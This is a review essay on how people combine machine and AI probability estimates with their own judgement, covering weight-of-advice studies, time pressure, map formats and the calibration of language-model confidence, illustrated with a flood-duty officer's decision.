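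Whether the officer and the model used the same evidence can determine whether the officer should evacuate residents. If both estimates are 20%, the combined chance is about 6% when the evidence is independent and 20% when it is the same. With an evacuation threshold of 10%, the officer should evacuate only in the second case. An officer who doesn't know what evidence the model used can't tell which case applies.

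Weight of advice divides the change in a person's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the model's, so it can't capture how two estimates reinforce each other. When both estimates are 70%, the formula divides by zero. If an officer starts at 60% and the model gives 70% on independent evidence, with even prior odds, the right answer is about 78%, higher than either estimate. That is a weight of 1.8, which most researchers would record as 1.

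Radiologists seem to have trouble using an AI's probability when it is based on evidence they have also seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probability for each possible condition. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Yet on average, seeing its probabilities did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses, while seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did.

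Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight but also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. These errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present beforehand, and a radiologist and the AI both reach 70% because of the same shadow. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, but counts it as new, will raise their estimate to 78%, when it should stay at 70%.

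In Agarwal and colleagues' model, radiologists who give the AI too little weight still do better than they would without it, but those who count the evidence twice can do worse. In the experiment, the AI's figures helped when the AI was very confident, but did harm when it was uncertain or when the radiologists themselves were confident. This is some of the best evidence that a machine's figure can pull professionals too far, though the cause may be a mistake about the evidence rather than anchoring. To isolate anchoring, an experiment would have to show people a figure they knew to be random.

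### How much weight do people give a machine?

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound too low. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting the rank of songs in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how much one person would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the last experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

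In another experiment, participants in a visual estimation task got advice either from one randomly chosen earlier participant or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 participants. A random participant is about as accurate as anyone else, so the best weight on that person's advice is 0.5. Averaging 314 estimates removes nearly all the random error, so the best weight on the algorithm's advice is close to 1. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

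*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports a study much closer to the officer's situation. In it, 157 British general practitioners (GPs) estimated the chance of bowel cancer in 20 imaginary patients, before and after seeing a figure from an established risk calculator. The GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and their final estimates by 6.4 points. The average weight they gave the calculator's figure was 0.54, among the highest in research on advice.

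That average describes few of the individual answers. The GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure exactly in 27%. In only 12% did they end up near the middle between their own estimate and the calculator's. The further the calculator's figure was from their estimate, the more they moved, although the increase gradually slowed.

Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight to give the calculator's estimate was probably close to 1. That is reasonable for these patients because the GPs had little to add. The descriptions contained only facts relevant to the calculator. A GP who can examine a real patient may have good reason to depart from the calculator. The patients were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the calculator or the GP was right.

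In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), 283 palliative care clinicians estimated the chance that patients with advanced cancer would survive for two weeks. All of them received advice from the same prognostic algorithm, but half believed it came from another clinician. The algorithm group gave the advice more weight than the other group did, even though the researchers had told them the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse. This suggests that the word "algorithm" itself gives advice some extra influence. Both nurses and doctors responded this way, so the difference wasn't just due to doctors discounting advice from nurses.

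| Study and stated source of advice | Weight people gave | Weight that accuracy would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues: one random person | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Logg and colleagues: algorithm using 314 people's estimates | 0.34 | Close to 1 |
| Pálfi and colleagues: cancer risk calculator | 0.54 | Probably close to 1 |
| Bruun and colleagues: prognostic algorithm | 0.44 | Unknown, perhaps about 0.5 |
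| Bruun and colleagues: another clinician | 0.31 | Unknown, perhaps about 0.5 |

If the algorithm and the clinician are equally accurate, and averaging is the right way to combine their estimates, the clinicians in Bruun and colleagues' study should have given the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.5. By that standard, they used the algorithm about as much as they should have and relied too little on their own colleagues.

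People don't always give a machine's advice more weight than a person's. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. An expert may simply be more persuasive than the ordinary participants in most of Logg and colleagues' comparisons. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* notes that some studies find a preference for algorithms, some a preference for people and others no difference.

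### What if the machine gives only a verdict?

Many machines give a verdict instead of a probability. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means how the AI arrives at its advice.)

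The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' estimates were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before they saw its verdict and 66.2% afterwards. That gain was less than a third of what they would have gained by always following the AI. They left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time, which often did no harm because the AI agreed with them.

Participants underused the AI most clearly when they were unsure. Someone at 45% who sees "More likely Over 21" should move to about 69%, given how often the AI was right about each group and assuming its verdict is independent of their own impression. People who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points. Across all answers, Kovach and colleagues estimate that participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.51, where Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) would give it 1. This measure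 differs from weight of advice, which can be calculated only when the advice is a figure.

The AI and the participants judged the same photographs, so their judgements weren't fully independent. But the overlap seems modest, since they agreed on 62.5% of the faces and would have agreed on roughly 56% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Shared evidence could justify moving somewhat less than the rule suggests, but probably not this much less.

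People who were almost certain responded very differently when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the chance at 10% or lower raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average, while the same calculation would have raised it to only about 7%. Many of them had probably been too sure of themselves, and the AI's disagreement may have made them realise it, so someone can move further than their stated belief would justify and still end up with a better estimate.

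Telling people how accurate the machine is may not help. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group, and this barely changed how they used it. Pálfi and colleagues told half of their GPs that the calculator distinguished correctly between patients with and without cancer about 90% of the time, and this made no clear difference either. That figure describes discrimination, so the GPs couldn't have learned from it whether 6 in 100 patients with a 6% estimate really have cancer. Most of the GPs also trusted such calculators already.

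### Does it matter which estimate comes first?

A person's own first estimate can be an anchor too. Pálfi and colleagues expect that GPs would end up closer to the calculator's figure if they saw it straight away than if they first had to commit to a number. Most of the weights above come from people who had already written down an estimate, whereas the officer at 2:10 a.m. sees the model's 30% before forming any view of the storm. The weights may therefore understate a machine's pull in ordinary use.

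Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for someone who never gave a first estimate. They have to compare that person's answers with those of similar people who saw a different figure or no figure, or with the same person's answers to other cases.

In one such experiment, people used an AI's advice well even though they saw it from the start. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 people to identify everyday things, such as cats and trucks, in distorted pictures. On most trials, an AI's suggestions appeared beside the picture, with darker green showing greater confidence. People did better with the AI than without it, even when the AI was less accurate than they were, and they did not just copy it.

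But these people were very good at recognising everyday things, and they learned the right answer after each of 256 pictures. An officer who sees one serious flood in ten years has neither advantage. The experiment also had no group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, so it can't show which order is better. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists assess each case first without the AI and then with it, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

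Asking for a first estimate might still be worthwhile because it records information that the person has and the machine lacks. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a tension between imitating an algorithm and preserving human strengths. People working without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5% of their predictions, while the algorithm never did. Most emergencies have some risk, but an officer who knows that a trailer park was cleared yesterday can rightly put the risk to its residents at zero, even if the model's figure is higher. However, writing down a first estimate takes time, and time pressure may change how strongly that estimate and the machine's figure anchor the person.

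### Do experts resist good advice?

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, along with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed how much the person in the photograph weighed and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, even on the photograph, where their expertise was no help. Pálfi and colleagues put the professionals' average weights on advice at between 0.15 and 0.30.

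Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm's advice made the professionals less accurate than the public. That conclusion rests on only three events. For one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The experiment is therefore better evidence that professionals ignore advice than that they are wrong to ignore it.

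An officer who discounts advice this heavily could make the wrong decision. Suppose the threshold for evacuating the trailer park is 10%, the officer's first estimate is 5%, and the model gives 30%. An officer who gives the model a weight of 0.54, like the average GP, ends up at 18.5% and evacuates the park. An officer who gives it a weight of 0.15 ends up just below 9% and does not evacuate.

The GPs were experts too, with an average of 14 years' experience, so expertise doesn't always make people resist a machine. They knew the study was about algorithms, and most liked the idea, which may have made them unusually receptive. Among Bruun and colleagues' clinicians, those with up to five years in palliative care gave advice a weight of 0.43, while those with more experience gave it about 0.35.

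Confidence may matter more than experience. GPs who gave a narrower range around their first estimate changed it less, and so did the more confident participants in the experiment with faces. That is sensible if their confidence is justified, but people as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's surveys will resist advice they need.

These studies of clinicians and security professionals gave professionals a probability from a machine, which few of the experiments on weather or intelligence did. None put them under real time pressure. Kovach and colleagues allowed people 60 seconds for each face, but the typical participant took only seven.

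### What happens after the machine makes a mistake?

People can quickly lose trust in a machine. Logg and colleagues describe experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. They were more forgiving of their own mistakes than of the algorithm's. People who hadn't seen the algorithm's record generally liked it at least as much as human judgement, so these experiments don't show that people dislike algorithms from the start.

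It makes sense to consider an adviser's record when it is long enough. Pálfi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions with help from either a good or a poor adviser, and had to learn from feedback which kind they had. Participants gave the good adviser an average weight of 0.52 and the poor one 0.26.

Learning from feedback is much harder when the forecasts are probabilities of rare events. An officer who treats a dry night after a 30% forecast as a mistake could stop using a well-calibrated model. Pálfi and colleagues point out that a GP sees too few possible cancers to judge a risk calculator from personal experience, and suggest looking at results for a whole clinic or group of clinics. A flood model likewise needs checking against records from many rivers and years.

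## What changes when there is little time to decide?

People under time pressure tend to make slightly worse judgements, and in several experiments they also followed a machine more closely. In the most detailed study of professionals, those given a ten-second countdown made slightly worse judgements and followed the machine slightly more closely, though following it more may have been justified. In other experiments, hurried people followed the machine no more closely, or less closely. The most likely reason for these mixed results is that people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have, which may be the machine's or their own.

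### Countdowns, workloads and stakes

The duty officer at 2:10 a.m. has a deadline, a lot of other work, and lives at stake. Studies often mix these pressures, but they can affect people differently. A countdown limits the time for one decision. A heavy workload lets people choose where to save time, so they can rush the easy cases and slow down for a hard one. High stakes don't reduce the time available, and can make people take longer.

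Haduong and Smith (2024) tested financial stakes and time pressure separately in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 crowdworkers to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time. Participants normally earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For eight of the reviews, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. For another eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

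The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit made them faster and less accurate. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, and on average left ten seconds unused. Haduong and Smith attributed the drop in performance to rushing, so a clock on the screen may do harm even when people have enough time.

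Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that varied the stakes, not the time available to decide. AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward.

Some psychologists use "time pressure" only for time limits that make people feel stressed. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) distinguishes these from time limits in general. This matters when interpreting the experiments because most of them set a limit and assume it causes stress. Even without stress, an officer can have too little time to check a forecast.

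### What does haste do to a judgement?

People can respond to a deadline by doing the same thinking faster rather than by thinking less. In *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, Li, Liu and colleagues recorded brain activity during a risk-taking task and concluded that people under time pressure sped up their calculation of what each option was worth.

They can also use less information. An officer might look at the nearest river gauge and skip the radar. According to research reviewed in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, people in a hurry generally consider fewer options and use fewer but more important facts. They also give more weight to bad news and take fewer risks, so the officer might evacuate sooner.

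A more drastic response is to switch to a simpler rule, such as doing whatever the software recommends. But greater use of the software doesn't prove that people have made this switch. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions with the help of automation. Under time pressure, the planners used the automation more often, but the study found no significant change in how they solved the problem.

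Researchers who study AI advice most often mention anchoring as the explanation. On this account, people start from the figure on the screen and adjust until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people with less time stop sooner and end up closer to the machine's estimate. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) notes that stopping early can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time.

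That paper also gives a formula for how a person's own evidence and an AI's advice combine. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = (own evidence)^α × (AI's advice)^β × (starting odds)^γ,

where "own evidence" and "AI's advice" are the factors by which each should multiply the odds. For someone who reasons perfectly, α, β and γ are all 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β is greater than 1.

Suppose that half of all storms like tonight's cause a flood, so the starting odds are even. The officer's gauge readings should multiply the odds of a flood by four, and the model's verdict of "no flood" should divide them by three. The correct odds are therefore 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of a flood. An officer who gives the verdict double weight (β = 2) gets 4 to 9, or 31%. An officer who weights the verdict correctly but gives the gauge readings half weight (α = 0.5) gets 2 to 3, or 40%.

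Under time pressure, two officers might both agree with a model that a flood is unlikely, one because they anchored on its estimate and the other because they didn't have time to read the gauges properly. Most experiments measure how often people agree with the machine or how far they move towards it, so it's hard to tell these two effects of haste apart from the results.

### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

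In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of a pathology staff a machine's percentage and a real countdown. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells.

Everyone first did this alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's percentage and markings of the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI system rather than made-up answers. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

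| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average weight on the AI's figure | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error whether or not people were in a hurry. It reduced it by about 3 points under the countdown and 2 points without it, but chance could easily explain that difference. The countdown made people working alone slightly less accurate, an effect that was only just statistically significant. The decline was smaller for people with the AI and not statistically significant.

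Under time pressure, the weight that pathologists gave the AI's figure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase that Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring. But people should rely more on the AI when their own estimates become less reliable. Suppose that the AI is as accurate as an unhurried pathologist and that their errors are unrelated, so the best weight on the AI without time pressure is 0.5. The countdown raised the average error of pathologists working alone by 13%, which means an error variance about 27% higher. The best weight then becomes 1.27/2.27, or 0.56. Under these assumptions, an ideal user would have increased the weight on the AI by the same amount as the pathologists did.

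The measure may also exaggerate the rise. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that ignores the direction of a change. Someone who estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 70% and then changes to 20% has moved away from the AI but still gets a weight of 0.17. Pathologists who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers even if they ignore the AI, and their answers probably differ more when they rush. In a regression that takes direction into account, the AI's influence also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, but less consistent first estimates could have raised that figure too.

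The overturned judgements are more worrying, but there were only 38 of them in the 560 assessments made with the AI, or about 7%. In each, a person who had been correct alone agreed with the AI when it was wrong. A judgement counted as correct if it put the share of tumour cells on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. The risk when the AI is wrong is higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include all the images on which it was right.

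The countdown didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. The errors varied so much within each group of 19 that this gap is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues give only descriptive figures for it.

In another 29 assessments, following the AI moved someone from the wrong side of 25%, the threshold for the DNA test, to the right side. Moves to the wrong side were slightly more common, even though the AI made estimates more accurate on average. An emergency office could face the same problem with a model that improves most of its staff's estimates but misleads them near the threshold for action.

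*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when 28 pathology experts did the same task and the AI repeated their own mistakes. The experts stayed closer to the AI's figure when it matched their earlier error, a form of confirmation bias. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Experts in a hurry followed the AI more in general, and whether its figure matched theirs made less difference.

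This experiment comes closest to the officer's situation because it gave professionals a machine's figure and limited their time. But the figure was the share of tumour cells in an image, which a person with enough time could check by counting. The officer's figure is the probability of an event, which nobody can check by looking at the river. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists normally feel rushed because of the number of samples waiting, not because of a countdown on each one.

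### Do other experiments find the same thing?

*Offloading Score* (2026) refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools, and it uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance on AI. It gave 20 people one hour to complete coding tasks and another 20 four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure would give the hurried group higher scores. But several of the papers it cites as evidence report mixed results.

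The first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* supports the usual view. Its 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts about each student and an AI's prediction of "pass" or "fail". They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, but secretly reversed a correct prediction for eight of the 36 students. Participants knew enough to spot these mistakes, and more time helped them do so. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

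In a larger experiment in the same paper, with 479 people, the effect of time appeared much smaller. The experiment compared people working alone with people who saw the AI's prediction. The results below are for students for whom the AI's prediction was wrong and had low confidence.

| What people had | Seconds per student | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| AI's prediction | 18 | 36.4% |
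| AI's prediction | 10 or 25, at random | 36.2% |
| AI's prediction | 25 | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction and a label saying its confidence was low | 25 | 43.8% |

When the AI was wrong about a student, giving people seven more seconds raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing the AI raised it by 24. Even people with plenty of time were strongly drawn to the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. Across all students, including those the AI was right about, every group answered 61–62% correctly.

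In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before they answered. Others saw them only after answering, and could then change their answer. Another group got a mixture of both formats and puzzles without AI help, and a control group had no AI. The timed versions showed one clock for the whole session and another to hurry people through each puzzle, so they combined a countdown with a workload.

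In an experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were quicker than the other groups and followed wrong advice more often. Without time pressure, these differences didn't appear.

An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes, and its results were less clear. People changed their behaviour when they first faced time pressure, but kept behaving in much the same way after the timers disappeared. If hurried habits persist like this, experiments that test the same person with and without a timer will underestimate the effect of time pressure, which could help explain why some other experiments find small effects. The results also suggest that an officer who gets used to accepting the model's figure on busy nights may keep doing so on quiet ones.

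In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) gave every participant a 20-minute time limit, so the study can't show the effect of the limit itself. Under the same limit, participants who often followed wrong advice reported putting in less effort and feeling less pressure than those who didn't. Copying the AI presumably made them feel less rushed. A supervisor who looks for stressed staff may therefore miss those who have stopped checking the AI's advice.

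In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants study a problem and answer it, then see the AI's suggestion and make a final decision. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision, which is close to the opposite of the usual view. The effect of more time at the start depended on the task.

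Rieger and Manzey (2022) asked people to search X-rays of luggage in either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before people looked at the bag, the shorter limit made them less accurate whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. Later papers disagree about what this shows. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as a case of people relying less on machines when time is short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it as a sign that haste may make people rely on machines too much. A more useful result, which both readings miss, is that people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, under either time limit.

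Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and in some blocks an AI gave a recommendation after they had read the scenario. They attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. The researchers found no effect of either the time limit or the AI on these choices.

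Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and at 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. Salatino and colleagues connect this to over-reliance, but they don't report how often participants followed the AI, and people can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding differently. The result is still of some interest given the allegations that officers spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza.

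Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the automation's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

### Whose answer came first?

Changing an answer takes time, so people in a hurry may keep the one they already have, whether it came from the machine or from their own first look. This would explain much of the disagreement.

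| Experiment | When people saw the machine's answer | What less time did |
|---|---|---|
| *Deciding Fast and Slow*, first experiment | Before answering | They rejected fewer wrong predictions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | From the start of the second round | They gave its figure more weight |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Before answering | They followed wrong advice more than other groups did |
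| Cao and colleagues | After their own answer | They followed the machine less |
| Haduong and Smith | After their own answer | They gave up more correct answers |

Haduong and Smith's result is the exception. Their participants had already committed to an answer, yet under the time limit they were more likely to abandon a correct one for the AI's wrong one. Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But when the AI gave explanations, hurried people were also less likely to let it correct their mistakes, whereas people who relied on it more would have accepted more of its good advice as well as more of its bad. In their statistical models, time pressure affected accuracy but neither of the two measures of reliance. Hurried people may instead have chosen more carelessly between their own answer and the AI's.

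The effect of time pressure also depends on the quality of the advice. In drone target-detection experiments by Rice and colleagues, time pressure made people depend more on an automated aid, which improved the results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when it wasn't. In *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns like QR codes with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When people had enough time, they tended to go against the AI that was right 60% of the time, even though its advice was better than chance. Time pressure reduced this tendency but didn't make people rely more on the better AI. Having less time can therefore help when people are too ready to reject useful advice.

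The officer sees the model's 30% first, and the experiments suggest that an officer in a hurry will mostly keep that figure. Keeping it is little problem if the model is well calibrated. The officer still has to notice that 30% is above a 10% threshold, and none of these experiments tested whether haste makes that step harder. Participants mostly had to give an answer that was right or wrong, rather than decide whether a small chance was large enough to act on.

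Their deadlines were also far shorter than the officer's. Ten minutes, unlike four seconds, may be enough to phone someone at the river. But the officer also has to reach the drivers and the police in that time, so he or she could have very little left to think about the forecast.

### Which format works best against the clock?

Very few experiments have varied both the display of an uncertain forecast and the time people have to use it. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* identifies only two earlier studies of how time pressure affects map-based decisions that involve uncertainty.

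In a series of experiments with 180 participants, Cheong and colleagues (2016) asked people to decide whether to evacuate from a wildfire, and compared five kinds of map with a text description. When people had time to think, the format made little difference to how well they decided. Under time pressure, they did best with maps that used different colours for different levels of risk, while text and maps with simple boundary lines were among the worst formats. Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, add that without time pressure, people evacuated more often after reading the text than after seeing a map. A format that makes people more cautious when they have time may therefore be a poor choice for urgent decisions.

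In the other study, Wilkening and Fabrikant (2011) asked people to find safe places to land a helicopter among six marked sites. A site was safe if its slope was less than 14%. People did best with a map that showed the slope in colour, and they were more accurate under moderate time pressure than under either low or high pressure. A little urgency may help people concentrate. This pattern means that an experiment can find that more time pressure improves accuracy, reduces it or makes no difference, depending on which two time limits it compares.

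*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* used a similar rescue task, in which some maps marked where the slope data were uncertain. Neither the markings nor the time limit affected how many correct choices people made. When two landing sites were equally good, people tended to avoid the one with uncertain data, even if that meant landing further from the person they had to rescue. An officer might similarly treat a wide range around a probability as a reason to wait.

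Maps of volcanic hazards can have similar effects. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes a study of 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand. Maps that combined the hazards into zones from low to high could make them see a greater threat than maps that showed the area of each hazard separately. The combined maps could also lead them to take fewer risks in decisions under pressure, though more cautious decisions aren't always better.

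Colour helps people find the dangerous part of a map quickly, but it may not help an officer who has one probability for one trailer park. None of these experiments tested whether "30%", "3 in 10" or "unlikely" leads to better decisions when that officer has only minutes left.

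## Can people tell when an AI adviser's stated confidence deserves trust?

People are poor at judging from a language model's explanation whether its answer is right. They do better when the model's wording reflects the probability it has computed, but a better sense of when the AI is right hasn't always led to better decisions. One reason is that people also need to know when the AI has better information than they do, and even a perfectly calibrated percentage may not show that.

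### Which confidence does the user see?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes probabilities for the possible next words as it writes. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each option. Users don't normally see these internal probabilities. They see only the model's stated confidence, if any, which may be a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". They judge how likely the answer is to be right from that and from the answer's tone, length and fluency.

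The probability a model assigns to its answer can be very different from the probability people infer from its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that assigns its chosen answer a 46% probability, while a person who reads its explanation thinks the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

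People can also easily confuse confidence in an answer with the probability of an event. Suppose the duty officer asks a model whether the river will top the levee by 3:00, and the screen shows "No flood (confidence 70%)". If the figure is calibrated, there is a 30% chance of a flood. That exceeds an action threshold of 10%, so the officer should wake the residents. But the display looks like a reason to let them sleep, even though it contains the same information as "30% chance of a flood".

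### What do people infer from an explanation?

Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Each person read the model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was correct, without seeing the model's own internal probability.

The table shows how well the models' internal probabilities and people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The human estimates in the table come from people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

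| Model | Its internal probability | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

People also overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal probabilities, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that gets most everyday questions right could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

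In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's estimates rose and fell with these phrases, as they should. But people also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes, so an officer in a hurry would lose nothing by skipping it. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 57% with the bare statement (about nine words).

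Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the phrase always matched the internal probability. They did this by keeping only the responses where it did, not by running another experiment. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, but a gap remained between people and the models.

People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People had little knowledge of their own to use, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who learns that an answer is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three is right.

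The duty officer is in a better position because the officer has only two choices. An officer who learns that a "no flood" forecast has only a 70% chance of being right can order an evacuation without a better forecast.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also produce text that supports an answer simply because it has already given that answer. They tested neither idea. The three models they studied are now old, so the gaps may have changed, though people's trust in long answers probably depends less on the model. The participants were members of the public with no stated deadline, and the questions had known answers and were not about future events.

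### How well calibrated are current models?

A model's calibration depends on the task and on how the user gets its confidence estimate. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the internal probabilities were somewhat too high on multiple-choice questions and somewhat too low on trivia. They also cite research finding that asking a model to state its confidence is generally less accurate than reading the internal probability. Asking it to reason step by step first can help.

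The role a user gives the model may also affect whether its stated confidence deserves trust. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that overconfidence, especially in "Expert" roles, may lead people to trust wrong answers. An emergency office that begins its instructions with "You are an expert hydrologist" should therefore check whether this changes the model's percentages.

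*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the bigger problem is now discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Language models can estimate fairly well how often they will be wrong, but they are much worse at identifying which answers are wrong. In the paper's example, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce the error rate among the answers it gives to 5% by withholding the least certain ones, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

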